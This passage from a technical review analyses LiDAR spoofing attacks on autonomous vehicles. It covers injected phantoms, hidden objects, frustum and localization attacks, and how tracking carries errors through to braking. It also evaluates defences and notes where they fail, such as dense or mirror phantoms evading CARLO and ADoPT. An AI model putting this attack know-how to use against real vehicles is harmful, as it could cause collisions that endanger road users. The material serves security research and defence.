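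Raising the score threshold to 0.7 would still reject many phantoms, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to hide real cars. In most removal settings, fewer than 20% of the cars that a detector still found scored above 0.7. For PTT, the most common score fell by 0.59 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What earlier scans contribute

The multi-scan detectors tested by Zhang, Panse and colleagues relied mostly on the latest scan, even though earlier scans could reveal that a car had suddenly appeared or disappeared. With a 40-degree sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked scan, when its other three scans were still clean, and about 90% by the fourth. The miss rate dropped to about 15% as soon as one clean scan arrived, although the other three still came from the attack. PTT recovered similarly, from about 85% to 10%.

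Relying on the latest scan helps these detectors recover quickly after a removal attack. But it also means that their memory gives little protection against a phantom that appears suddenly, because they use past scans to refine current detections rather than to check whether the detected objects are real.

CenterPoint-4f's miss rate nearly doubled between the first attacked scan and the fourth, so the clean scans from before the attack had initially prevented about half of the misses.

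### Camera images did not reject the phantoms

The simulation changes only the LiDAR data, so the camera images still show an empty road where the phantom stands. LoGoNet, which uses both LiDAR and cameras, reported 37% of the largest fixed phantoms as real objects, slightly more than CenterPoint did from LiDAR alone. When the attack removed LiDAR data across a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed every target car, although the camera images still showed them.

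LoGoNet uses images to add detail to the LiDAR measurements, but it does not check whether the two sensors agree. If the LiDAR points look like a car, it can report one without support from the camera. Zhang, Panse and colleagues acknowledge that LoGoNet's designers did not intend it as a defence. They tested no other camera-LiDAR detector, so their result shows that adding a camera does not automatically protect a vehicle, but it does not show that every way of combining the sensors would fail.

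### Do better detectors accept more phantoms?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues mainly conclude that detectors with better scores on clean data resist removal attacks better but are more vulnerable to injection attacks. They support this with a regression that has an *R*² of 0.87, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one quantity accounts for 87% of the variation in the other, which indicates a close relationship.

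But the line relates each detector's ranking under injection to its ranking under removal, without using clean accuracy. In a similar calculation with the figures in the table above, clean mAP accounts for only a little over half of the variation in how often detectors accept the largest fixed phantoms.

The nine detectors also provide fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence, because MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all take their candidate boxes from CenterPoint-4f, which is itself a version of CenterPoint. If CenterPoint-4f proposes a box around a phantom, the other three start with the same mistake. When the removal sector widened from 30 to 40 degrees, the mAP of all four rose by between 2.1 and 2.6 points, although a wider sector at almost the same deletion rate should do more harm. The four increases seem to have a single, unexplained cause.

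The number of scans a detector uses predicts its behavior under attack better than its score on clean data does. The five single-scan detectors accepted 32 to 37% of the largest fixed phantoms, while the four multi-scan detectors accepted 45 to 54%. DSVT scores almost five points higher than CenterPoint-4f on clean data but accepted fewer phantoms. The two versions of CenterPoint give the most direct comparison. Going from one scan to four raised phantom acceptance from 32 to 45% but reduced the share of cars missed in a 60-degree sector from 77 to 59%.

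Merging the scans could be enough to produce both changes. After four scans, a phantom with 800 points per scan has 3,200, which makes it easier to recognise as a car, and a real car that keeps 100 points per scan has 400, which makes it easier to find. Multi-scan detectors also tend to score better on clean data for the same reason, so clean accuracy and vulnerability to phantoms would rise together even if neither caused the other.

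There is some evidence that a detector's accuracy by itself affects how readily it accepts phantoms. For phantoms moving with the vehicle, acceptance among the single-scan detectors ranged from 10% for CenterPoint, the least accurate, to 28% for DSVT, the most accurate. But the phantoms consist of returns from real cars, so a detector that is better at finding cars should also be better at finding copies of them. The higher acceptance need not mean that accurate detectors are especially vulnerable to attack. Testing the same detectors on real cars with the same number of points, at the same distances, would show how much of the difference comes from their general ability to detect cars.

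The effective sample is also smaller than 460,000 point clouds, because the scans within one attack show nearly the same thing. Each altered copy contains 195 × 3 = 585 attacks, and treating each attack as one trial gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The 22-point gap between CenterPoint and MSF-8f is well outside that margin, but the one-point gap between CenterPoint and PHiM is too small to show that either performs better.

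### Cars the detector would have missed anyway

The paper's definition of a successful removal doesn't exclude cars that the detector also misses on clean data, so some of the counted removals may not be due to the attack. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 cars without an attack and 77 with one. If the 77 include those 20, the attack hid 57 of the 80 cars the detector would otherwise have found, or 71% rather than 77%.

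This affects weaker detectors more, because they miss more cars before any attack, so it could account for part of the advantage that stronger detectors seem to have under removal attacks. One graph in the paper shows a miss rate of zero before the attack. That is consistent with excluding cars the detector had already missed, but it could also mean only that the count had not started.

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues did exclude them in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, their study of edited point clouds. Their attack success rates on Waymo differed from the conventional ones by no more than two percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring, but they also counted an attack as successful if the detector still labelled the object correctly but with a confidence below 0.15. The first change lowers the rate and the second raises it,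 so the two may have cancelled out.

### Does pasting objects into training scenes cause the problem?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method, usually called ground-truth sampling, teaches detectors to accept phantoms. Public LiDAR datasets are small. KITTI has about 15,000 frames, compared with 328,000 images in a standard photo collection, according to *Curricular Object Manipulation in LiDAR-based Object Detection* (2023). Researchers therefore cut annotated cars, cyclists and pedestrians out of the training recordings, store their points in a database and paste random selections into other scenes, so that the detector sees many more labelled objects per scan. The technique goes back to the detector SECOND, and popular toolkits for training detectors include it.

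The usual procedure for pasting objects into training scans checks only that a pasted object doesn't collide with another one. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) points out that it does not consider whether the sensor could have seen the object or what the object would have hidden. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) notes that the object keeps its original position relative to the sensor, so it can end up inside a wall or behind a building. It is still labeled as a real car, so training rewards the detector for accepting a car-shaped group of points even when they don't fit their surroundings.

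An injected phantom is also a group of car-shaped points in a scene where it doesn't belong, so the suspicion is reasonable. Two papers give it some indirect support, though neither result involves an attack. *Real-Aug* (2023) shows examples in which more realistic placement led to fewer false boxes than ordinary pasting. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) reports that pasting reduced accuracy for some kinds of object when the detector was used with a different sensor or dataset, and that adding objects recorded with a different vertical field of view largely reversed the loss.

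Unlike the pasted objects, the phantoms in *ATLAS* have correct shadows, because the simulation deletes the true returns behind them. A detector that had learned to reject cars without shadows would not reject these phantoms on that basis. However a detector is trained, a single scan may contain no clue that a well-placed phantom is false.

To investigate the cause, Zhang, Panse and colleagues built a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) and added it to PHiM. LOT divides the space around the vehicle into cells by direction and distance. It estimates which cells contain an object, predicts the same thing from the sectors it has already processed, and gives the two equal weight:

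final estimate = 0.5 × current estimate + 0.5 × prediction

It then discards the data in low-confidence cells before PHiM detects objects. Its memory carries over from one sector to the next only within a scan, so it cannot detect that a car was absent a tenth of a second earlier.

To save computing time, the researchers trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo training data and tested them on a fifth of the attacks. Each attack figure below is an average over the six settings for that kind of attack.

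| Measure | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Phantoms accepted | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Cars missed under removal | 94.1% | 92.1% |

LOT made removal attacks slightly less effective and injection attacks slightly more effective. The researchers reason that errors cannot have built up over time, since each test uses only one scan. They take this as support for their other explanation, that training with pasted objects biases detectors towards accepting phantom objects.

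That doesn't follow, because the comparison changes the memory module but not the pasting, so it cannot isolate the effect of pasting. LOT also raised clean mAP by 5.3 points. A detector that finds more real cars would probably miss fewer under removal attacks and accept more copies of cars, even without a bias from training.

The differences are also small. The increase of 2.4 percentage points in accepted phantoms is an average over six settings, and in one of them, the largest phantoms moving with the vehicle, acceptance fell slightly. A fifth of the benchmark contains only about 117 attacks per setting. Both versions were tested on the same attacks, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be with separate samples of that size, but each version was trained only once.

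The paper's summary attributes the vulnerability to pasting, but its discussion says only that pasting "may bias" detectors, which is closer to what the evidence supports. A direct test would train the same detector with ordinary pasting, with pasting that accounts for shadows, and with none. Because pasting usually improves accuracy, the test would also need to compare how well each version detects real cars with as few points as the phantoms. The explanation would be convincing if removing pasting reduced the acceptance of phantoms much more than the detection of those real cars.

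### LiDAR-SHIELD and attacks on the network

Researchers often release attack software that works with only one detector, and others have to rebuild the original software environment to use it. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the detector in its existing environment and communicates with it through three web requests. One retrieves basic information about the model, another its output, and the third its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the model's error. A developer can connect a new detector by writing a short piece of loading code.

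Most of its attacks are white-box, meaning they use the network's gradients to find the changes that harm it most. *ATLAS* instead simulates a laser's effect on the sensor without using any information about the detector. Gkillas and colleagues tested SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 simulated scans from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector kept at the largest setting of each attack.

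| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move points by up to 10 cm | 65% | 11% | 73% | 3% |
| Delete the 1.5% of points that matter most | 68% | 57% | 85% | 80% |
| Add 300 points, adjusted by up to 70 cm | 71% | 77% | 77% | 90% |

No roadside attacker could reliably produce changes this precise. In the *PhantomLiDAR* simulations of physical interference, distance errors of the same size reduced detectors' average precision on KITTI by less than 8%. PointPillars dropped to 11% here because the software chose the direction of each movement to do as much damage as possible.

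The framework also includes LiDAttack, which works without gradients. It adds 20 points near a target and tries different arrangements of them, checking the detector's output up to 1,000 times. Gkillas and colleagues call it black-box, but it still needs that output, which the roadside attackers in *ATLAS* would not have.

LiDAttack reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI by about a quarter, from 70.4 to 52.5. Chandorkar and colleagues used the same method against four other detectors on nuScenes and Waymo, and the losses were typically below 2.6%. This result covers only one method, so their conclusion that the detectors were robust to black-box attacks is too general. The sensor-level attacks in *ATLAS* also need no access to the detector, and they often succeed.

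The two studies also differ on which detector design is more vulnerable. When Gkillas and colleagues moved points, PointPillars, which divides space into columns, lost far more accuracy than SECOND, which uses small cells. Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different method of moving points, developed by other researchers. On Waymo, a small-cell version of CenterPoint lost 91% of its average precision for cars, while PointPillars lost 9%. The datasets, attack methods and most of the detectors differ, so neither study establishes that one design is safer. Chandorkar and colleagues also found that newer detectors were about as vulnerable as older ones.

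LiDAR-SHIELD also tests segmentation, in which a network labels every point instead of drawing boxes. The accuracy score is the average IoU between the predicted and true labels. An attack that used gradients lowered the score of LENet, a segmentation network, from 64.7 to 38.3. An attack without gradients, under the same limit on the size of the changes, lowered it to 19.5. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks, which have access to gradients, as an upper limit on the risk. But an attack with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so the gradient attack was probably not strong enough, and a detector could pass that test and still be vulnerable.

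## When does a perception error become a dangerous manoeuvre?

A false or missed detection endangers people only if the other sensors fail to correct it, tracking keeps it for long enough, and the planner acts on it while the vehicle is close enough for a wrong decision to matter. Few attack studies follow an error through all of these stages. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localization and found that researchers had tested only four of them against software that combines several sensors.

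### What each stage requires

For each attack, Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew a graph that runs from the manipulated sensor to the crash or needless stop. They rated the errors along the way for how precisely the attacker controls them, how many scans in a row they last and how near to the vehicle they appear. They also wrote down what must be true for one error to cause the next. For the two LiDAR attacks, the main conditions are:

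| Stage | A phantom causes braking if | A hidden object causes a collision if |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors | the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors |
| Tracking | the detector reports it in several scans | the detector misses it in almost every scan |
| Planning | it is close ahead, or its predicted path leads there | it is close ahead, in the vehicle's path |

The ratings are only "low", "medium" or "high", so a graph can show where an attack is likely to fail but not how often it would cause a crash. The conditions also assume separate modules for detection, tracking and planning. The review leaves out designs in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, and the conditions may not hold for them.

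Tracking makes hiding an object harder than creating a false one. Detectors often miss objects, so trackers keep an object through a few missed detections. A phantom only has to appear often enough to start a track. The review's highest rating for duration requires success in at least 90% of scans, and even that may not hide an obstacle for long. If each of the roughly twelve scans over the braking distance at 60 km/h were an independent trial, an attack that works in 90% of scans would work in all twelve only 28% of the time (0.9¹² = 0.28). At 96% per scan, it would be 61%. The true figures are probably higher, because misses tend to come in runs and a single detection may not be enough to start a track.

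Phantoms have a different weakness. They must be close to force hard braking, but a real car at close range returns a dense cloud of points that is hard to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider phantoms within five metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors. They describe using a moving phantom farther away instead. The prediction software extends the phantom's track into the vehicle's path, and the planner brakes for a predicted collision a second or two ahead.

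### When the camera disagrees

Fusion is the first stage that can stop a false detection. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested it with two kinds of phantom object in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Their attacker could add up to 200 points to the LiDAR data but knew nothing about the detector and could not interfere with the camera.

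The simple version placed points shaped like a half-hidden car in front of the vehicle, regardless of what the camera image showed there. It generally succeeded in under 5% of attempts against three of the four fusion detectors tested. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its general tendency to detect objects that aren't there, since nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data are false.

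The second version relied on a single camera measuring direction but not distance. The attacker puts the false points in the same direction as a real car, but nearer or farther away. The image shows a car in that direction, so it appears to confirm the false points. Hallyburton and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a rectangle in an image.

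Frustum PointNet, one of the detectors, first finds a car in the image and then searches the LiDAR points in that direction for one object. If it selects the false points, it reports a phantom car and misses the real one. In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and had 238 points. Adding 20 points about seven metres behind it made the detector report the car at the false position.

The researchers simulated over 75 million such attacks on KITTI recordings, using seven detectors, some with cameras and some without. For nearly all cars between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a phantom. At 35 metres, some combination also hid about half of the cars from every detector except EPNET.

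These percentages are not comparable with the 5% for simple phantoms. They are the share of cars with a weakness to at least one tested combination, and a roadside attacker cannot try thousands of combinations and check the detector's output each time. The results still show that agreement between camera and LiDAR is weak evidence when the camera cannot check the distance. Radar measures distance directly and could contradict such a phantom, but none of the tested detectors used it.

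Protection against simple phantoms also depends on the fusion design. Frustum PointNet can report a car only if the camera has already detected one. LoGoNet has no such requirement, and it accepted 37% of the largest fixed phantoms in *ATLAS*. Those phantoms had at least 500 points, so the stronger attack may explain part of the difference.

Hallyburton and colleagues also used a real laser and a VLP-16 sensor to move a cluster of false points back and forth behind a car. The laser and the sensor were both stationary, so this experiment does not show that the attack works on a vehicle in traffic.

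### When a second LiDAR sees the same place

A vehicle can also compare or combine data from several LiDARs. Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, using a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of a vehicle and its surroundings, here part of Tokyo. The vehicle ran Autoware with the CenterPoint detector and carried one, two or three virtual VLP-16 sensors. The two-sensor version had one sensor seven centimetres above the other, while the three-sensor version had one in the middle and another about half a metre to either side.

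The simulated attacker always targeted only the central sensor. One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points by one to three metres. The other deleted every return in a sector up to 40 degrees wide. Autoware merges the point clouds before it detects objects, so data from the other sensors partly fills the gap.

The table shows how far the extra sensors reduced the attack success rate at full strength, compared with a single LiDAR:

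| Attack and target | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
|---|---|---|
| Points moved, vehicles | 75% | 83% |
| Sector deleted, vehicles | 65% | 83% |
| Points moved, pedestrians | 100% | 100% |
| Sector deleted, pedestrians | 55% | 75% |

These reductions are relative, so if deleting a sector hid every vehicle from a system with one LiDAR, it would still hide 35% of them from a system with two and 17% from a system with three.

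The pedestrian figures mean very little, because an attack can't hide people the detector already misses. With one LiDAR, CenterPoint found fewer than 5% of the simulated pedestrians, even though Lee and colleagues had lowered the overlap required for a detection to count as correct. The researchers attribute the low detection rate to the difference between the detector's training data and the simulation, and they draw no firm conclusion about pedestrians.

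The vehicle results are more convincing, but two of them are inconsistent. When the attacker moved 400 points, the detector found about 30% of vehicles using one LiDAR and over 99% using two or three. With two or three, the attack can therefore have made the detector miss less than 1% of vehicles, which should be a much larger reduction than 75 or 83%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both measures still indicate that a second view of the same area helps considerably.

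How much a second sensor would help on a road depends on whether the attacker can reach only one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the attacker would have to disturb every sensor with a view of the target. One broad beam might disturb two sensors seven centimetres apart, particularly with flooding, which needs no separate timing for each sensor. Sensors at opposite corners of the roof should be harder to attack together.

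The study tested only hidden objects. Merging point clouds restores missing points but does not remove false ones, so a phantom injected into one LiDAR would remain in the combined cloud. To reject it, the software would have to detect that the other LiDARs' beams passed through the phantom's location.

### How tracking can carry an error further

Tracking software predicts where each object should be in the next scan and discards detections that are too far from the prediction. For distance alone, the test is

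*g* = (detected distance − predicted distance)² / σ²

where σ is the uncertainty of the comparison. A limit of 6.6 would accept 99% of genuine detections. If σ is half a metre, a detection one metre from its predicted place gives *g* = 4 and passes, while one that is two metres off gives *g* = 16 and fails. A sudden jump therefore gets rejected, but a series of small steps can pass, because each accepted step also shifts the next prediction.

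Hallyburton and colleagues fed false detections to a tracker that uses a test of this kind. In their first example, the vehicle was waiting at an intersection with another car 35 metres away. The attacker added ten clusters of points over two seconds, each nearer than the last. The detector reported eight of them, and the tracker accepted all eight. The tracker then predicted that the car would hit the vehicle in just over a second, although the real car had not moved.

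In the second example, the vehicle was following a car at 90 km/h. Five clusters of added points in one second, each a little farther away, made the tracker estimate that the car ahead was accelerating. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, would then speed up towards a car that was no faster than before. An attack that adds points could therefore cause the kind of collision usually associated with attacks that hide objects. Each example used one chosen scene and ended at the predicted track, so neither provides a success rate or evidence of an actual crash.

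Smaller perception errors can also cause larger errors later in the driving software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues altered nuScenes data so that the label of a nearby object switched between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker dropped the car and started a new track for a motorcycle. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the software stopped predicting where the car would go. In another test, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a camera-LiDAR detector missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. They made both changes in software and have not shown that a laser could cause them.

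Complete driving systems can also stop errors that get through a simpler test setup. Baidu's Apollo smooths each object's track before predicting its path, and it may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. One published attack placed objects around a parked car so that the prediction software expected the car to pull out, which caused needless braking. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, so the error would end there. Earlier researchers had also fooled a neural network that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. In other cases, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. Their review infers the effect of these features from Apollo's design and reports no driving test, but the features are good reasons not to treat three connected research models as a complete vehicle.

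### When the vehicle misjudges its own position

A vehicle can also leave its lane even if it detects every car around it. Localization software finds the vehicle's position by working out the shift and rotation that line up the surfaces in each scan with those in earlier scans or a stored map. On a road between two long walls, the walls fix the vehicle's side-to-side position but give little information about how far it has travelled. The software has to get that from the few surfaces that face along the road, such as a building at the end.

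Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, measure this dependence for each point:

importance = |*u* · *v*|

If we ignore rotation, *u* is the direction in which the whole scan constrains the position least, and *v* is the direction in which this one point constrains it most. The point's importance is 1 if *u* and *v* are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A place is vulnerable if its important points lie close together, because one laser can disturb most of them. Open areas tend to be more vulnerable than streets lined with buildings. The researchers suggest that operators use the score to decide where a robot needs extra sensors.

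They tested the attack on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c and calculated its position with three localization programs. The table gives the average error, as a root mean square, under flooding and under injection of false points:

| Localization program | Removal by flooding | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

According to the paper's summary, errors exceeded 4.2 metres for all three programs, which is roughly true of removal but not of injection. Either attack would be serious if the vehicle steered by the result, since a shift of 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a highway is enough to touch the lane line. Injection had usually been more effective than removal in simulation. Nagata and colleagues think it did worse on the real vehicle because synchronisation problems limited them to injecting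 points into eight to ten of the sensor's 32 layers.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which removed distant surfaces that might have helped the software locate the vehicle. The software also used neither satellite positioning nor an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The figures are errors in the calculated position, and the experiment did not show a vehicle driving out of its lane.

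*D-SLAMSpoof* addresses two of these limits. It injects flat or corner-shaped surfaces and moves them between scans, rather than injecting a stationary curved wall. The matching software then repeatedly makes similar errors in the same direction, and they add up. In simulated attacks from 100 positions along each of three routes with many solid surfaces nearby, *D-SLAMSpoof* reports position errors of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Two of the three localization programs also used an inertial sensor, so adding one is not enough if the software still trusts the LiDAR when the sensors disagree.

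The success rate of nearly 100% in the physical experiment comes from running each localization program 100 times on the same recordings, with different random starting values. These runs show that the result did not depend on the starting values, but they are not equivalent to 100 separate attacks in different places. The researchers also made the recordings indoors, not on a road.

Both papers used older Velodyne sensors in their physical tests. On newer sensors, timing randomization should largely prevent the injection in *D-SLAMSpoof*. *SLAMSpoof*'s flooding results may hold for sensors with timing randomization, but probably not for those with pulse fingerprinting.

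Position errors can also distort how the vehicle's software represents other traffic. Zhang, Luo and colleagues shifted a vehicle's calculated position by less than a metre, which made all the surrounding traffic appear displaced. In their example, the prediction software then forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle, although the detector and tracker were working correctly.

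### From a decision to a moving vehicle

Hallyburton and colleagues used a simulator to trace the effect of one attack through to braking. They recorded a drive behind another car, added false points to the recording and ran Apollo on the result. Apollo detected a new object close ahead and commanded emergency braking. When the researchers replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator, the vehicle stopped in the middle of its lane.

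This test replayed a recorded drive, so it was not quite closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's decisions change what its sensors see next. Apollo's commands matched the original drive until the braking began, so the replay is reasonable evidence that the attack would trigger emergency braking. It cannot show what Apollo would have done a second later, because a braking vehicle would have seen the scene from a different place. The Autoware road tests were closed-loop and produced both a collision and a needless stop, but only at 15 km/h or less.

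Results showing the limits of these attacks deserve the same weight. Simple phantoms that fooled LiDAR-only detectors mostly failed against three fusion detectors, and an extra LiDAR kept many vehicles visible. These tests also measured only the detector's output. None of these studies repeated one attack many times on a complete driving system and counted the crashes, so a 90% success rate against a detector could mean many crashes or very few.

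### Needless braking and failure to brake

The two attack types cause different kinds of harm. Suppose a vehicle at 60 km/h brakes hard for a phantom and stops in 20 metres. A driver 15 metres behind, who can brake equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, travels 25 metres before braking. The second car hits the first while travelling about 37 km/h faster. If the two cars weigh the same and stay in contact, the impact changes each car's speed by about half that difference. If the gap were more than 25 metres, the cars would not collide.

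A stationary obstacle that stays hidden for the whole approach is hit at the full 60 km/h. If the detector finds it again when *r* metres remain, and the vehicle brakes at once, the impact speed is

60 × √(1 − *r*/20) km/h

for any *r* up to 20. Finding the obstacle with 10 metres left, half the braking distance, still means an impact at 42 km/h. Most of the reduction in speed comes at the end of braking, so even a short delay matters. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, nothing absorbs the impact for them.

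A successful removal attack is therefore usually more dangerous than a successful phantom. It is also harder to carry out, because it needs a real obstacle in the vehicle's path and has to work in almost every scan. A phantom can appear on an empty road, but its worst effects depend on whether another vehicle is following and how closely. It can also keep a vehicle stationary, as the phantom wall did in the Autoware test. On a fast road, a stopped car is an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

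## Which defences work, and how have they been tested?

A defence against one kind of LiDAR attack usually misses others. In tests with real lasers, two sensor designs recovered most of the points or vehicles that flooding attacks would have erased. In recorded data, a software filter called MirrorGuard removed 96% of the points in phantom objects created by mirrors. Older software checks can catch phantoms that appear suddenly, but they also raise many false alarms.

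The data a defence can recover depends on where it acts. During a flooding attack, the true echo still reaches the receiver, so a defence inside the sensor can try to detect it. Once the sensor has reported a false point instead, software that reads the point cloud can raise an alarm or delete the point, but it cannot restore the lost echo, as Nonaka and colleagues point out.

### Marking pulses by strength as well as timing

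A dense flood can get past ordinary pulse fingerprinting by chance, so the chip that Nonaka and colleagues designed checks the relative strength of two pulses as well as the interval between them. For each measurement, the sensor picks a random interval Δ*t* and a random strength ratio *r*. It accepts two echoes with measured values Δ*t*′ and *r*′ only if

|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ ε

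where τ and ε are the errors it tolerates. The ratio survives the journey because distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, although very strong light can overload the receiver and distort it. Suppose one in ten false pairs has an acceptable interval and one in five has an acceptable ratio. If the two are independent, only one pair in 50 passes both checks.

The researchers flooded a prototype indoors while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without the new check, every measurement failed and the pedestrian disappeared, but with it 73% of measurements were correct. That would probably be enough for a detector to find the pedestrian, since Sato and colleagues estimated that hiding one requires a 95% loss.

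Nonaka and colleagues used a real laser and receiver, but the chip did not yet authenticate pulses as it measured. Instead, they scanned the scene twice, at two pulse strengths, and applied the authentication check to the recorded data afterwards. They tested only the simpler form of flooding. The adaptive form, which overcame ordinary fingerprinting on commercial sensors, might get more false pulses past the check.

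### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

A LiDAR receiver measures how the strength of incoming light changes over the listening period, producing a record called the full waveform. Most sensors report only the strongest peak and discard the rest, so they lose the true echo when a false pulse is stronger. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* presents PULSAR-Net, a neural network that searches the full waveform for the true echo before the sensor discards it.

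Many sensors measure several directions at once, and PULSAR-Net relies on this. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every active receiver records the same false pulses. True echoes differ between receivers because each of the sensor's own beams hits a surface at its own distance. If two receivers both record pulses after 100, 200 and 300 nanoseconds, and one also records a pulse after 240, the extra pulse is probably a real echo from an object 36 metres away. The network labels each moment of the waveform as background, echo or attack, masks the attack, and takes the strongest remaining peak.

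The researchers trained this defence on waveforms simulated from KITTI and nuScenes recordings, with floods denser and less regular than those in published attacks. On simulated nuScenes data with five directions measured at once, it placed 86% of points within half a metre of their true distance. With one direction measured at a time, that fell to 68%, and PointPillars then detected almost nothing. The defence would therefore do little for a sensor that measures one direction at a time.

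They then flooded a production-ready LiDAR that measures 96 directions at once and recorded 700 scans of stationary and driving scenes. The CenterPoint detector, working from the reconstructed points, found 92% of the vehicles the attack had erased in the stationary scenes and 73% in the driving scenes, where speeds reached 30.5 km/h. The driving scenes had no matching runs without an attack, so the detector might have missed some of the remaining 27% anyway.

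Reconstruction can also create objects that do not exist, and the researchers have not analysed how often this happens in driving. They expect a vehicle to switch on PULSAR-Net only after a separate system detects an attack. The network processes about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for current sensors if the vehicle can dedicate such a card to it.

### Beams that pass through a car

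CARLO, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020 together with their injection attack, checks whether laser beams passed through a detected car. A real car stops them at its visible surface, so most of the space inside the detector's box lies hidden. A phantom made of a few dozen points has gaps, and beams continue through the box to the road or buildings beyond. CARLO divides the box into small cells and calculates

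*f* = cells that beams crossed / all cells in the box

If a box has 800 cells and beams crossed 600 of them, *f* is 0.75, far too high for a solid car. Tracing the beams takes about a tenth of a second per vehicle, so CARLO first counts the returns behind the box and traces beams only if the count is inconclusive.

On KITTI recordings with up to 200 false points added, CARLO cut the attack success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%. Simulated attackers who knew the design also failed, but they too were limited to 200 points. Later attackers injected thousands of points into an older sensor. CARLO would have little to detect if a phantom were dense enough to block the beams and the true returns behind it were missing, as they are behind the phantoms in *ATLAS*.

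Shadow-Catcher, a related method, checks whether a detected object has a shadow behind it, as a real car should. This can expose a phantom when the area behind it is still visible. The material that Kobayashi and colleagues laid on the road could be harder to detect this way, since that attack works by creating a shadow.

### Objects without a past

A real car rarely appears suddenly, so software can look for fake ones by comparing each scan with earlier ones. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) proposes 3D-TC2, which uses a neural network to predict from 20 previous scans what should occupy each cell of a top-down map. If the detector reports a car where the network predicted mostly background, 3D-TC2 flags it. The researchers added one fake car to each of 362 recorded scans. 3D-TC2 caught more than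 98% of the fake cars and could process 41 scans a second.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) replaces boxes with groups of neighbouring points. This avoids errors in the detector's boxes, which are often loose around small objects. The method estimates how each group is moving, shifts the points from earlier scans to where they should be now, and lays them over the new scan. A group that contains only points from the new scan counts as suspicious.

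They also retested the two older methods on nuScenes recordings with dense phantoms:

| Defence | Clean scans flagged | False cars caught | False cyclists caught | False pedestrians caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked scans about equally often, so its alarms barely distinguished them. Cho and colleagues attribute the weak results of both methods to boxes that fit badly or surround nothing. Scoring whole scans instead of individual boxes probably contributes too, because one wrongly rejected box flags its scan. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of boxes and a scan contains ten, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

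ADoPT caught over 85% of attacks and gave false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean scans. It detected 1.7 to 2 times as many fake pedestrians as the older methods, with less than a quarter of their false alarms. All these results come from tests that added points to recordings in software, without firing a laser at a sensor.

3D-TC2 uses a history of 20 scans, which is about one second on nuScenes. A phantom that has been present for longer fills that whole history, so the check has to catch it soon after it appears, when it most resembles a real car emerging from behind a truck. You et al. tested phantoms that lasted a single scan, which is the easiest case to detect.

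CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT are designed to find phantom objects, and none reports an object that an attack has hidden. Software could in principle flag a car that vanishes between scans, but it would then have to determine whether another vehicle had driven in front of that car.

### MirrorGuard

Mirror phantoms defeat these checks for a different reason. A real surface produces every point, so the phantom can be dense and move consistently. Bouferroum and colleagues applied the published criteria to 191 phantoms in real recordings of the mirror attack by Yahia and colleagues. Neither CARLO's criterion nor ADoPT's flagged any of them when the box fitted tightly. Shadow-Catcher's criterion flagged ordinary simulated cars about as often as phantoms. These were reimplementations, and the version of ADoPT was simplified, but zero detections out of 191 leave little doubt that the CARLO and ADoPT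 criteria miss tightly boxed mirror phantoms.

MirrorGuard, their own defence, looks for the mirror as well as the phantom. It uses three physical cues:
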